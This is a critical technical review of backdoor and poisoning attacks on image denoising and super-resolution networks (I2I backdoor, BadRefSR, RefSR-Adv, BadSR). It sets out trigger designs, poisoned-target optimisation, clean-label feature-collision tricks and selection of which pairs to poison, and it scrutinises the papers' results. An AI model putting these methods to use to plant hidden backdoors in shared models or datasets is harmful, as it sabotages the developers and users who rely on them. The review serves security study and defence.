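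PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When the gradients conflict, the version in the I2I backdoor replaces the backdoor's gradient with

g_b − ( g_b · g_m / ‖g_m‖² ) g_m

where the dot stands for the inner product. The subtraction removes the part of g_b that points against g_m and keeps the rest. If the gradients don't conflict, both stay as they are.

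For example, suppose a network has only two weights, with main-task gradient g_m = (1, 0) and backdoor gradient g_b = (−1, 2). The gradients conflict because their inner product is −1. Their plain sum is (0, 2). For a small step, progress on each task is proportional to the inner product of its gradient with this sum, which is 0 for the main task and 4 for the backdoor, so the main task stalls. Projection changes g_b to (0, 2) and the sum to (1, 2), which makes the inner products 1 for the main task and 3 for the backdoor.

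In the original method, Yu, Kumar and colleagues project each gradient against the other. With the same numbers, this gives 0.8 for the main task and 4 for the backdoor. The one-sided formula in the I2I backdoor therefore protects ordinary performance better, which suits an attacker whose model has to pass a buyer's tests.

Conflict between gradients is not necessarily harmful. Yu, Kumar and colleagues suspect that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply, so that a step that looks good for the task with the larger gradient harms the other task more than expected. Jiang and colleagues say that conflicts are common in their training but give no measurements of them. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also prove that, for two convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the best solution or a point where the gradients are directly opposed, but the losses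 of deep networks are not convex. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse in general. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether PCGrad helps a backdoor.

### Clean results on five denoisers

The experiments cover two tasks, denoising and super-resolution, and five architectures, DPIR, SCUNet, MPRNet, MIRNet and ESRGAN. Besides the UAP, Jiang and colleagues tried six triggers from attacks on classifiers:

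- a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner of a 128 × 128 picture
- a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise
- a shift of all colours
- an Instagram filter
- the target image, blended in at 10%
- the target image again, added as a faint reflection (the "refool" trigger)

With four ways of weighting the tasks, this makes 28 backdoored models per architecture and task. The table shows denoising with PCGrad. The columns from "No attack" to "Noise trigger" give the SSIM between the correct picture and the output for an ordinary noisy picture. The last column gives the SSIM between the bug and the output for a picture with the UAP.

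| Denoiser | No attack | UAP | Patch | Noise trigger | Similarity to the bug (UAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.8936 | 0.8939 | 0.7372 | 0.8649 | 0.9991 |
| SCUNet | 0.8839 | 0.8753 | 0.7667 | 0.8752 | 0.9986 |
| MPRNet | 0.9081 | 0.9151 | 0.7452 | 0.7240 | 0.9995 |
| MIRNet | 0.9172 | 0.9060 | 0.8575 | 0.6991 | 0.9994 |
| ESRGAN | 0.9112 | 0.9086 | 0.4988 | 0.5912 | 0.9992 |

With the UAP, every denoiser returns an almost exact copy of the bug and loses little quality on ordinary pictures. The patch produces the bug just as well, with a similarity of 0.9996 on DPIR, but it lowers clean SSIM from 0.89 to 0.74. A buyer who tried such a model on a few photographs would probably reject it as a bad denoiser without suspecting a backdoor.

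The patch's weakness is surprising, since small patches work so well against classifiers. One likely reason is that when a network computes each output pixel mainly from its surroundings, a patch in one corner has little effect on the opposite corner. The patch worked best on MIRNet, which processes the picture at several scales at once. The noise trigger has a different problem, because a denoiser learns to remove noise, but the backdoor requires it to treat one sample of noise as a signal. The same trigger did much better in super-resolution, where removing noise is not the task. On ESRGAN, it left clean SSIM at 0.8752, slightly above the UAP's 0.8728.

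Blending in a faint copy of the bug worked nearly as well as the UAP. Its clean SSIM was 0.8832 on DPIR and 0.8759 on SCUNet, where it scored slightly higher than the UAP. The blended trigger reproduced the bug less exactly, at 0.93 and 0.91, but the attack still clearly succeeds if the attacker only wants the wrong picture to appear.

Jiang and colleagues rank the triggers by adding the clean SSIM to the similarity to the bug. They say in the journal version that the UAP always has the highest total, and in the preprint that it does in most cases. It ranks first on every architecture if each trigger gets the weighting method that suits it best, and in 34 of 40 cases if every combination of architecture, task and weighting is counted separately. The sum is a questionable measure of stealth because it treats a loss of 0.05 on ordinary pictures as equal to a loss of 0.05 in the copy of the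 bug, when only the loss on ordinary pictures would make a tester suspicious.

### Very few test pictures

The clean scores for denoising come from a test set called CSet8, which has only eight pictures, judging by its name. The clean scores for super-resolution come from Set14, which has 14. With eight pictures, a change of 0.02 in one picture's SSIM changes the average by 0.0025, which is about the difference between the clean and backdoored ESRGAN denoisers.

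Other results in the table suggest that the third decimal is unreliable. MPRNet scored 0.0070 higher with the backdoor, and MIRNet scored 0.0112 lower. The attack shouldn't improve a denoiser, so these differences are probably partly due to chance in training. Jiang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no repeated runs. DPIR's scores of 0.8939 and 0.8936 therefore suggest that any damage is small, but they can't show that there is none.

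A further experiment suggests that the backdoor makes ordinary results slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues retrained clean and backdoored versions of all five networks for both tasks with LPIPS in place of the squared pixel error, and also used LPIPS to score them. The backdoored model was worse in all ten comparisons, by between 1.6% and 5.8%. On DPIR, for example, the distance from the correct picture rose from 0.0217 to 0.0228 in denoising and from 0.0752 to 0.0770 in super-resolution. Ten out of ten would be unlikely if the backdoor had no effect. No user would see a difference of this size, and even a tester would need a clean model trained in the same way to find it.

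### Super-resolution

The UAP does less well when the task is to enlarge pictures. These are the results with PCGrad:

| Super-resolution network | Clean SSIM, no attack | Clean SSIM, UAP | Change | Similarity to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.8381 | 0.8201 | −0.0180 | 0.9862 |
| SCUNet | 0.8492 | 0.8357 | −0.0135 | 0.8750 |
| MPRNet | 0.8737 | 0.8719 | −0.0018 | 0.9879 |
| MIRNet | 0.8673 | 0.8692 | +0.0019 | 0.9949 |
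| ESRGAN | 0.8650 | 0.8728 | +0.0078 | 0.9969 |

DPIR loses 0.018, half the 0.036 gap between the best and worst unattacked networks. Someone choosing between published models might pass over the backdoored DPIR for that reason alone. On SCUNet, the backdoor lowers quality on clean images and still reproduces the bug only at 0.875. No weighting method got SCUNet above 0.91 with the UAP.

DPIR's loss depends heavily on how the attacker balances the tasks. It was 0.046 with fixed weights and 0.052 with dynamic weight averaging, more than the gap between the architectures, but only 0.007 with uncertainty weighting. An attacker who tries several methods and publishes the best model will do better than the PCGrad figures.

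Averaging over the five networks shows how much the choice of method matters for the UAP in general:

| Weighting method | Denoising, clean SSIM | Denoising, similarity to the bug | Super-resolution, clean SSIM | Super-resolution, similarity to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.903 | | 0.859 | |
| Fixed weights | 0.902 | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.956 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.893 | 0.996 | 0.855 | 0.976 |
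| Dynamic weight averaging | 0.882 | 0.982 | 0.843 | 0.970 |
| PCGrad | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.854 | 0.968 |

For denoising, fixed weights preserve ordinary quality as well as any of the adaptive methods. Dynamic weight averaging gives the worst results on clean pictures in both tasks. Jiang and colleagues favour the three adaptive methods mainly because training loss fell faster with them than with fixed weights on all five networks. They used PCGrad for the remaining experiments because the methods took similar amounts of time. PCGrad is therefore a convenience for the attacker. The choice of trigger matters far more, and a defence that prevented PCGrad's gradient projection would gain little.

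Jiang and colleagues also propose a harmless use for the backdoor. A sender hides a picture of a text message in a network's weights by making it the backdoor's target image, and a receiver retrieves it using a triggered picture.

### A denoiser that misleads the classifier behind it

A bug on the screen can reveal the attack, so Jiang and colleagues built another version for denoisers whose output goes to a classifier or detector. This version returns a properly denoised picture with a faint pattern that makes the classifier or detector fail.

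This attack uses two patterns. The trigger t goes on the noisy input, as before. The pattern u appears in the output, and the attacker computes it against a classifier instead of a denoiser. He takes a classifier of his own, adds u to one picture after another, and adjusts u whenever the classifier still gives the same answer as without it. The result is a single faint pattern that changes the classifier's answer on many pictures. Backdoor training then uses a different target for every picture:

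F(x + t) → y + u

where y is the noise-free picture. The denoiser learns to remove the noise and the trigger, and to put u in their place.

The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the victim uses. Patterns like u often work on classifiers they weren't computed against, because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues computed u against one classifier, ResNet152, and tested it on ResNet50, VGG19 and MobileNetV2, using pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

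The target y + u is also much closer to a normal restoration than a picture of a bug is, so the two losses should conflict less. The results on ordinary pictures are consistent with this. The classifiers' accuracy was on average half a percentage point lower with a backdoored denoiser in front than with a clean one, and the largest drop among the 15 combinations was 1.4 points. These averages are also more reliable than those for image quality. All the percentages are multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with a test on 5,000 pictures.

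Jiang and colleagues report visibility figures for the triggered input, but not for u in the denoised picture. Someone comparing that picture with a clean denoiser's output might or might not see a faint texture.

### Ordinary errors in the success rate

The reported attack success rate (ASR) on the three classifiers is between 72.5% and 85.9%. Even without an attack, the classifiers mislabel about a third of ordinary pictures processed by a clean denoiser, with accuracy between 64% and 72%.

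Whether those mistakes are part of the success rate depends on how Jiang and colleagues counted. They state the goal as a change in the classifier's answer compared with its answer for the noise-free picture, but don't give a formula for the rate. If they compared answers with the true labels, as tests on ImageNet usually do, every ordinary mistake counts as a success. For the DPIR denoiser, this reading gives the following:

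| Classifier | Wrong on ordinary pictures | Reported ASR | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 28.5% | 72.5% | 44.0 |
| VGG19 | 34.6% | 85.9% | 51.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 35.3% | 74.9% | 39.6 |

Across all five denoisers, the difference is between 38 and 51 points. Assuming the trigger never corrects a mistake, it makes ResNet50 misclassify about 61% of the pictures it would otherwise get right, and VGG19 about 78%.

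If Jiang and colleagues instead counted changes from the classifier's answer for the noise-free picture, a picture that the classifier gets wrong both times is not a success, and less needs to be subtracted from the success rate. Some subtraction is still needed because denoising without a backdoor also loses detail and sometimes changes the answer. They don't report how often this happens.

The attack works on either reading. Measured against true labels, ResNet50's accuracy falls from 71.5% to 27.5% when the trigger is present, which is too low for any user to accept. But the attack's headline rate of 72 to 86% may include up to 37 points of ordinary error, so it is not comparable with rates for attacks on classifiers that start out almost perfect, such as the digit networks in BadNets.

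The paper also reports no results for triggered pictures passed through a clean denoiser. The trigger changes the input by up to 15 or 20 grey levels, and some of that change could survive denoising and confuse a classifier without the backdoor. Nor does the paper test the simpler attack of adding u directly to the noisy picture and leaving the denoiser alone. If u survived a clean denoiser reasonably well, the backdoor would add little. Denoisers tend to remove faint patterns, so the backdoor probably adds something, but how much is unknown.

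### False objects in the detector

For detectors, the pattern u is meant only to make them report objects that aren't there. Jiang and colleagues computed it against YOLOv3, a common detector, with a small network called MobileNetv1 as its backbone (the part that extracts features from the picture). They tested it on YOLOv3 with three other backbones, using photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset.

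The success rate ranged from 68.0% to 87.2%. Apart from small variations between denoisers, it was lowest with the EfficientNet backbone, at 68 to 72%, and highest with MobileNetv2, at 81 to 87%. MobileNetv2 is the direct successor of the backbone that the attacker used, which may explain some of its vulnerability. A more important limitation is that all four detectors are versions of YOLOv3. The result shows that the attack survives a change of backbone, but it is little evidence about detectors with a different design. The 2024 attack on image compressors lost roughly half of its effect on unfamiliar labelling networks, and a similar drop seems possible with such detectors.

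Readers can't subtract ordinary errors from the detector figures as they can for classifiers, because Jiang and colleagues don't report the share of pictures on which the detectors normally go wrong. They measure normal quality by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how well the reported boxes match the real objects over the whole dataset. The stated goal is that the detector's output for the triggered picture differs from its output for the noise-free one. Under a strict reading, one extra box in a crowded street would be enough. The natural comparison would be the number of extra boxes an ordinary denoised picture produces, which they don't give.

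On ordinary pictures, the backdoor's effect on mAP varied more than its effect on the classifiers. When SCUNet processed the pictures first, mAP with the EfficientNet backbone fell by 3.8 points, from 75.9 to 72.1. With ESRGAN, mAP rose for all three backbones, by up to 2.6 points. A careful engineer replacing one denoiser with another could notice a loss of nearly four points. But the gains with ESRGAN suggest that retraining without a backdoor can also shift the score by two or three points in either direction. If so, the engineer would have little reason to blame an attack.

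## A trigger in the reference image: BadRefSR, 2025

The networks in the I2I experiments take one picture as input, whereas a reference-based super-resolution (RefSR) network takes two: a low-resolution picture to enlarge, and a sharp picture of something similar, called the reference, which it uses to add detail. *BadRefSR* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the trigger in the reference and leaves the low-resolution picture untouched. The attacker supplies only training data, and so has less control than the malicious provider in the I2I attack.

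### Borrowing detail from a second picture

An ordinary SR network can only guess at the lettering on a sign when the picture is too small to show it. A reference image may contain the missing detail. *Image Super-Resolution by Neural Texture Transfer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists photo albums, video frames and web image search as sources of references. *Reference-based Image and Video Super-Resolution via C2-Matching* (2022) introduces the WR-SR test set, whose references come from Google's image search, and *RASR* (2025) describes a system that automatically picks references from a database.

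TTSR, the network that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Texture Transformer Network for Image Super-Resolution*, proposed, first makes the two pictures comparable. It enlarges the input by simple interpolation, and it shrinks and re-enlarges the reference so that both are equally blurred. A small network then computes features qᵢ for each position i in the input and kⱼ for each position j in the blurred reference, and TTSR scores every pair:

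r(i, j) = (qᵢ / ‖qᵢ‖) · (kⱼ / ‖kⱼ‖)

For each i it takes the best-matching j and copies the features at that place in the original, sharp reference. The copied features form a map T, and the winning scores form a confidence map S. With F for the input's own features, the result is

F + conv(F, T) ⊙ S

where conv is a trained layer. A poor match has a low score, so it contributes little.

*MASA-SR* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) saves time by first finding the region of the reference most similar to each block of the input, then comparing patches only inside that region. It also corrects for differences in colour and brightness by subtracting the mean of the reference's features in each channel, dividing by their standard deviation, and rescaling the result to suit the input. When Lu and colleagues changed the brightness of a reference, the output hardly changed.

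A good reference can greatly improve the output. The network of Zhang, Wang and colleagues scored 25.42 dB with the most similar of the ordinary references and 33.87 dB with a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the correct answer. Whoever controls the reference therefore has a second input through which to influence the network.

### Changing the data and nothing else

With x for the low-resolution input, r for the reference, r′ for the same reference with a trigger, y for the correct output and B for the backdoor target image, the attacker wants

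F(x, r) = y

F(x, r′) = B

The attacker takes a share of the training examples, marks the reference image in each, replaces the training target with an image B, and publishes the dataset. Yang, Chen and colleagues used a photograph of letters, buildings and plants as B. When a developer trains a network on this dataset, it learns both to super-resolve images normally and to output B when the reference is marked.

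The six triggers come from attacks on classifiers: a small white square in the bottom right corner, a cartoon blended in at 5%, a photo filter, a uniform colour shift, a slight warp (WaNet) and a faint reflection (Refool). Most of them also appear in the I2I experiments. The training set has 11,871 pairs. At the main poisoning rate of 20%, about 2,370 of them share one target image, which anyone looking through the targets would notice.

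BadRefSR assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's network or training. The experiments only partly match this assumption, because they train both TTSR and MASA-SR with a pixel loss and a perceptual loss of equal weight. The standard recipes for both networks also include an adversarial loss, which rewards outputs that a second network cannot tell from real photographs, and TTSR's recipe gives the perceptual loss a weight of only 0.01. A developer following either recipe might get a different result.

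### The argument that nobody looks at the reference

Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that users care about the enlarged picture and pay little attention to the reference image, which doesn't appear in the output. They add that a reference normally differs from the input in brightness and other ways, so users won't notice a small further difference. Dai and Jiang (2026) make the same argument for their own attack in *RefSR-Adv*, and point out that a hash or digital signature on the low-resolution file would still be valid, since the attacker doesn't change that file.

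The argument is reasonable until the output appears, especially if software picks the reference. But if users look mainly at the output, they will see the attacker's photograph in place of their own, so the attack is no longer hidden once it works, as with the I2I backdoor's picture of a bug.

Even for the reference image, BadRefSR supports its claim that the trigger stays hidden only with reasoning. It has no test with people and no PSNR or LPIPS between marked and unmarked references. The reference naturally differs from the input, but this only hides the trigger from someone who compares those two images. Someone who looks at the reference can still see a white square, and someone who finds the original on the web can spot a filter.

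### MASA-SR: one good trigger and one that fires by itself

The PSNR figures below are for MASA-SR at a poisoning rate of 20%. CUFED5 is a test set of 126 everyday photographs with separate references, and Manga109 consists of Japanese comics. The "clean" columns show the output's PSNR against the correct picture when the reference is unmarked, and the "triggered" columns show its PSNR against B when the reference is marked.

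| Trigger | CUFED5, clean | CUFED5, triggered | Manga109, clean | Manga109, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 25.85 | | 29.10 | |
| Filter | 25.02 | 30.76 | 27.90 | 30.48 |
| Warp | 24.81 | 29.96 | 15.38 | 27.22 |
| Reflection | 24.54 | 28.20 | 27.74 | 21.62 |
| Blended cartoon | 24.74 | 27.76 | 28.92 | 24.76 |
| White square | 24.69 | 22.40 | 28.26 | 20.66 |
| Colour shift | 23.28 | 9.35 | 25.10 | 6.20 |

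The filter works best, with a PSNR of 30.76 dB. A typical output pixel is about 7 grey levels away from the attacker's picture, so the copy is recognisable. The attack also lowers PSNR on ordinary photographs by 0.83 dB. That is more than the 0.45 dB by which MASA-SR beat TTSR on the same test set when Lu and colleagues trained both networks for the highest PSNR. A developer would probably need a clean baseline model to notice the loss.

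The white square is the least effective of the triggers that work at all, perhaps because of how MASA-SR matches the reference to the input. The network uses only the parts of the reference that resemble the input, so a mark in one corner may not affect most of the output. A filter or a warp changes every patch that the network could copy.

A colour shift also changes every patch, but it fails completely as a trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues suspect this is because MASA-SR's training randomly varies brightness and colour, which teaches the network to ignore them. The correction step could also be the cause, since it removes this kind of uniform difference. Neither explains why the filter still works as a trigger, although a filter usually does more than shift all colours equally. Training with the failed trigger still lowers quality on clean photographs by 2.57 dB. If the network can't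 detect the trigger, the fifth of its training examples with the wrong target picture look like the rest, which would damage ordinary results without producing a backdoor.

The network with the warp trigger loses only about 1 dB on CUFED5, but almost 14 dB on clean comics and nearly 7 dB on Urban100, a set of photographs of buildings. The backdoor may be firing on unmarked pictures, and the published scores allow a rough check. With the failed colour trigger, more or less normal outputs for comics score 6.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.06 against B. If the warp network returns B for some of the clean comics and does as well on the others as the networks with the filter, reflection, cartoon and square triggers, its average PSNR implies that B appeared for 58% of the comics, and its average SSIM implies 56%. The same calculation gives 38% and 39% for the buildings.

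The two measures would be unlikely to agree so well if the network had only become worse at enlarging images. If this reading is right, a developer who tested the network on a few comics would see the attacker's photograph without using any trigger.

### TTSR: damage without a working backdoor

| Trigger | CUFED5, clean | CUFED5, triggered | Manga109, clean | Manga109, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
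| No attack | 25.65 | | 35.12 | |
| Filter | 23.71 | 13.06 | 31.29 | 11.79 |
| Warp | 23.77 | 14.80 | 25.54 | 14.69 |
| Reflection | 23.87 | 16.30 | 26.37 | 15.35 |
| Blended cartoon | 23.09 | 13.35 | 26.42 | 12.27 |
| White square | 23.91 | 13.35 | 29.52 | 14.87 |
| Colour shift | 23.96 | 13.00 | 30.79 | 13.68 |

The attack works less well on TTSR than Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest. They write that most triggers successfully compromised the model at this poisoning rate, and that the attack generally did better on MASA-SR than on TTSR. On TTSR, no trigger gets above 16.3 dB on any of the three test sets, and at 13 dB a typical pixel is off by 57 grey levels. The SSIM between the output and B is mostly between 0.09 and 0.25. The reflection trigger does somewhat better, at 0.35 to 0.40, which could mean a faint copy of B in every output or a good copy in some of them. Some of the figures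 may also be wrong, because the pair 13.35 dB and 0.104 appears three times, for two triggers and two test sets.

The triggers did affect TTSR. Judging by the colour trigger on MASA-SR, a normal output would score about 6 to 9 dB against B, so TTSR's 13 dB suggests an image that is neither the restoration nor the target.

BadRefSR does not explain this, but the original training recipe might. Yang, Yang and colleagues randomly flipped and rotated the training pictures, a common way to extend a dataset. If that step was kept, the network received the single picture B in eight orientations. Since a pixel loss favours blends, the network may have learned a blurred mixture of all eight, which could well score 13 dB. A reflection gives a clue to the orientation, while a filter or a colour shift does not. But the blended cartoon also gives a clue and did no better than the filter, so this is at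 most part of the explanation.

An attacker who only publishes data can't choose the developer's network or switch off such routine steps. The filter was the best trigger on MASA-SR but one of the worst on TTSR, and the attacker can't know which one the developer will train.

### Each picture as its own reference

TTSR's clean score falls by 3.8 to 9.6 dB on the Manga109 comics, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 dB on CUFED5. Much of this gap probably comes from the test setup. Manga109 and Urban100 have no reference images, so Yang, Chen and colleagues used the images themselves as references.

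That could mean the small input or the sharp original, and the baselines suggest that the two networks got different versions. The clean networks score within 0.2 dB of each other on CUFED5, but on Urban100 MASA-SR scores 25.43 dB and TTSR 31.64 dB. The MASA-SR score is close to those of Lu and colleagues, who used the small input as the reference and got 23.78 or 26.09 dB depending on the loss. Yang, Yang and colleagues did the same with TTSR and got 24.62 or 25.87 dB, so 31.64 dB is hard to explain unless the reference contained the sharp original. Yang, Chen and colleagues resized all pictures to 160 × 160 pixels, which also changes scores but should have affected both networks.

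If TTSR did receive the sharp original, its baseline of 35.12 dB mainly measures how well it copies, and the drop to 25.54 dB mainly the loss of that ability. A user who already had a sharp version would not need to enlarge the small one, so the CUFED5 figures are a better guide to what users would notice.

Using the small input as the reference may also help explain MASA-SR's false alarms with the warp trigger. Warping a picture resamples it, which blurs it slightly, and enlarging a small picture also leaves it blurred. The backdoored network may have responded to the blur as if it were the trigger.

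### From 10% to 40% poisoning

Yang, Chen and colleagues also trained MASA-SR at poisoning rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and tested it on CUFED5. As the rate rises, quality on clean images gets worse and triggered outputs get closer to B. They consider 10% enough to plant a backdoor and say that clean-image quality is still high at 40%. Results for the colour trigger hardly change beyond 20%.

The example pictures for the reflection trigger in BadRefSR include failures at the lower poisoning rates, where a marked reference doesn't produce the target at all. The paper gives no success rate, and an average PSNR can't distinguish a network that copies B perfectly half the time from one that always makes a mediocre copy. Even the lowest rate tested means some 1,190 altered pairs, so the results don't show whether the "small number" of poisoned samples in the attacker's description would be enough.

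### RefSR-Adv: an attack without any training

Dai and Jiang attack RefSR networks that nobody has tampered with. Their attacker has the network's weights and searches for a faint pattern δ to add to the reference, so as to make

‖F(x, r + δ) − F(x, r)‖

as large as possible. No pixel may change by more than 8 grey levels out of 255. The search starts from random values and takes 50 steps, and it produces a separate pattern for every pair of pictures. Besides TTSR and MASA-SR, the tests include two newer networks, DATSR and SSMTF. These are the results on CUFED5, in dB, for the versions trained with perceptual and adversarial losses:

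| Network | Clean reference | Attacked reference | Drop | Drop with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 25.40 | 21.84 | 3.56 | 0.01 |
| MASA-SR | 24.65 | 19.69 | 4.96 | 0.18 |
| DATSR | 27.76 | 17.12 | 10.64 | 0.14 |
| SSMTF | 28.13 | 18.88 | 9.25 | 0.20 |

Across three test sets and two ways of training each network, the drop ranged from 2.0 to 12.0 dB. The attacked references had a PSNR of 35.7 to 37.5 dB relative to the originals, a typical change of 3 to 4 grey levels. Random noise of comparable strength had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the particular pattern. BadRefSR has no similar control, such as running marked references through a clean network.

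The results independently confirm that a small change to the reference alone can spoil the output. The attack ruins textures, but the shapes remain because they come from the low-resolution input. A network can replace the whole scene with another photograph only if backdoor training has taught it to ignore that input.

Dai and Jiang attribute the relative robustness of TTSR and MASA-SR to shrinking the reference, which filters out fine patterns. This can only be part of the explanation, because both networks shrink the reference for matching but then copy from the full-size version. Still, these two networks, the ones in BadRefSR, are the least sensitive of the four, so DATSR or SSMTF might be easier to backdoor.

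Dai and Jiang also conclude that more similar references make DATSR more vulnerable, because the attack lowers its score by 10.64 dB with the most similar references and 8.63 dB with the least similar. This finding is weaker than it looks, since the attacked outputs score almost the same, at 17.12 and 17.56 dB. Most of the difference arises because DATSR scores higher without the attack when the reference is more similar.

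Neither attack covers the diffusion models that now lead the field, and some of these screen their references. *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents one that filters out irrelevant regions. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering What Matters, Transferring Only What Is Reliable*, use two filters. One blocks the overall impression of an unrelated reference, and the other checks that a matched patch in the reference also matches back to the same place in the input. With the second filter, the rate at which their model copied digits from the wrong barcode fell from 21.8% to 10.9%. Both filters screen out references that don't fit the input, so a suitable photograph with a slight colour filter over it would probably pass.

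## Poisoned training targets that look normal: BadSR, 2025

In a dataset poisoned with BadRefSR, the same photograph appears more than 2,000 times among the training targets, which would reveal the poisoning to anyone who looked through them. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this sign. It attacks ordinary super-resolution networks, which take a single input, using poisoned training pairs in which the target looks normal as well as the input.

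BadSR makes the same criticism of the I2I backdoor, where it matters less because users never see the training pairs. The criticism applies fully to BadRefSR, whose attacker publishes the data. BadRefSR sets a stealth goal only for the reference image.

### Clean-label attacks on classifiers

Attacks on classifiers had this problem first. Researchers now call attacks that use false labels, such as BadNets, dirty-label attacks. Clean-label attacks leave every label correct, and *Checkerboard* (2026) notes that this makes the data harder to audit.

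In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry measured how easily false labels can be detected. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. False labels tend to produce a high loss. About 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

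Turner and colleagues then tried marking only images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, but this failed. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. A picture of a bird labelled "bird" already contains good evidence for its label, so the network can learn to classify it with little use of the trigger. They therefore made the marked pictures harder to classify, either by using a generative network to move them slightly towards another class or by adding an adversarial perturbation. People still see a bird, but the network now learns the trigger more easily.

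Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, also kept the trigger out of the training data. They start with a picture a from the class that the attacker wants as the answer, and a picture s from another class with the trigger pasted on. They then look for a new picture z that makes

‖φ(z) − φ(s)‖²

small, where φ stands for the internal features of a trained network, while no pixel of z differs from a by more than 16 grey levels. A person sees a correctly labelled picture that looks like a, while the network computes features like those of s. The idea of making two different pictures collide in feature space comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Saha and colleagues put 100 such pictures into a class with 800 ordinary ones and retrained a classifier that chooses between two classes. Its accuracy was 98%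 on ordinary pictures and about 40% on pictures with the trigger.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks that keep the training labels correct usually have to poison more of the data and still succeed less often. Such attacks have become easier against classifiers, however. *Narcissus* (2022) reports a highly effective attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set, and *Checkerboard* computes its trigger from a formula, without training a substitute network.

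### Why a restoration network needs an altered target

Guo, Wen and colleagues say these methods don't carry over to super-resolution because it has no classes, but the lack of classes alone doesn't prevent a clean-label attack. *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger* (2024) describes one on networks that rate a picture's quality with a number. Many different pictures deserve about the same score, just as many deserve the label "bird", so an attacker can mark examples whose correct answer already suits him.

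In super-resolution, every input has its own correct answer. If the attacker marks an input x with a trigger δ and leaves the target y alone, training pushes the network towards

F(x + δ) = y

which teaches it to ignore the trigger. The attacker has to change the target somehow, and can only try to keep the change small. BadSR is therefore not a clean-label attack in the strict sense, because its poisoned targets are slightly wrong.

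### Moving the target in feature space

Guo, Wen and colleagues compute the altered target yₚ from the correct picture y and the backdoor target image B. They look for a yₚ that makes

‖φ(yₚ) − φ(B)‖²

small, subject to the limit

‖yₚ − y‖ ≤ ε

Here φ gives the features computed by a substitute network, which the attacker uses because he doesn't know the victim's network. The substitute is RRDBNet, the part of ESRGAN that produces the picture. The search takes 50 steps, or about 18 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

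BadSR's formula is almost the same as that of Saha and colleagues, but BadSR uses the altered picture differently. In their attack, the victim's network takes the altered picture as input and uses its features. In BadSR, the altered picture is the training target, and the loss compares the network's output with it pixel by pixel. The network learns to add the small difference between yₚ and y, whether or not that difference resembles B in any network's feature space. The resemblance can affect only software that later processes the output.

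It is also unclear what ε limits. Guo, Wen and colleagues define it as a limit on the length of the whole difference, ‖yₚ − y‖, and set it to 0.05. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a 128 × 128 picture within this limit would match the original at more than 70 dB, and no one could see the change. They report about 29 dB, which fits a cap of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, on each pixel. Their results for larger values of ε also fit a per-pixel cap.

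### A separate trigger for every input

The I2I backdoor uses one faint pattern for all pictures. BadSR computes a new pattern δ for each input, starting from random noise and adjusting it for 300 steps to maximise

λ₀ · ‖f(x + δ) − y‖ − λ₁ · LPIPS(x, x + δ) − λ₂ · max(0, ‖δ‖ − τ)

where f is the substitute network. The first term rewards a pattern that makes the substitute enlarge the picture badly. The LPIPS term penalises a visible change, and the last term penalises a pattern whose total size exceeds τ. The three weights are all 1.

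This trigger is an adversarial example against super-resolution, and it is computed without B. It differs from picture to picture, so the backdoored network has to recognise a kind of pattern instead of a fixed one. Each trigger takes about 71 seconds to compute, so the attacker can prepare stored photographs but not live video. The formula also requires the correct high-resolution picture y, which the attacker has for a test set but not for a small picture he wants to attack in practice. He could probably use a clean network's enlargement instead.

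Guo, Wen and colleagues call the trigger almost imperceptible and show example pictures, but they give no PSNR or LPIPS for the inputs that contain it. They set its "perturbation budget" to 1.0 without giving a unit. If this budget is τ and pixel values range from 0 to 1, the typical change to a pixel in a 32 × 32 input would be about 5 grey levels.

### Choosing which pairs to poison

Some training pairs affect a network more than others. For each candidate pair, Guo, Wen and colleagues compute the gradient of the backdoor loss with respect to the network's weights, and use the gradient's length g as a measure of influence. They then look for a set S of pairs that maximises

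(sum of g over all pairs in S) − λ · (number of pairs in S)

so that a pair must be influential enough to justify its place. They search with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of random sets, favours those with high scores, combines them into new sets, and now and then swaps some pairs at random.

As written, the formula doesn't need such a search. Each pair adds g − λ to the total regardless of which others are in the set, so the best set is all pairs with g above λ.

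The selection does help the attack. These are the results for LIIF, one of the five networks tested:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, random pairs | Attack success, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.35% | 68.42% |
| 10% | 80.10% | 85.73% |
| 20% | 88.45% | 91.02% |
| 30% | 90.22% | 91.92% |

The gain from selecting pairs is 18 points when 5% of the data is poisoned and less than 2 at 30%. Selected pairs also do more harm to ordinary results than random ones. At 5%, SSIM on clean pictures was 0.8185 with selected pairs and 0.8534 with random ones. The size of this gap is doubtful, because the unattacked LIIF network scored only 0.8216 elsewhere in the experiments, and poisoning 5% of the data shouldn't improve a network's score by 0.03.

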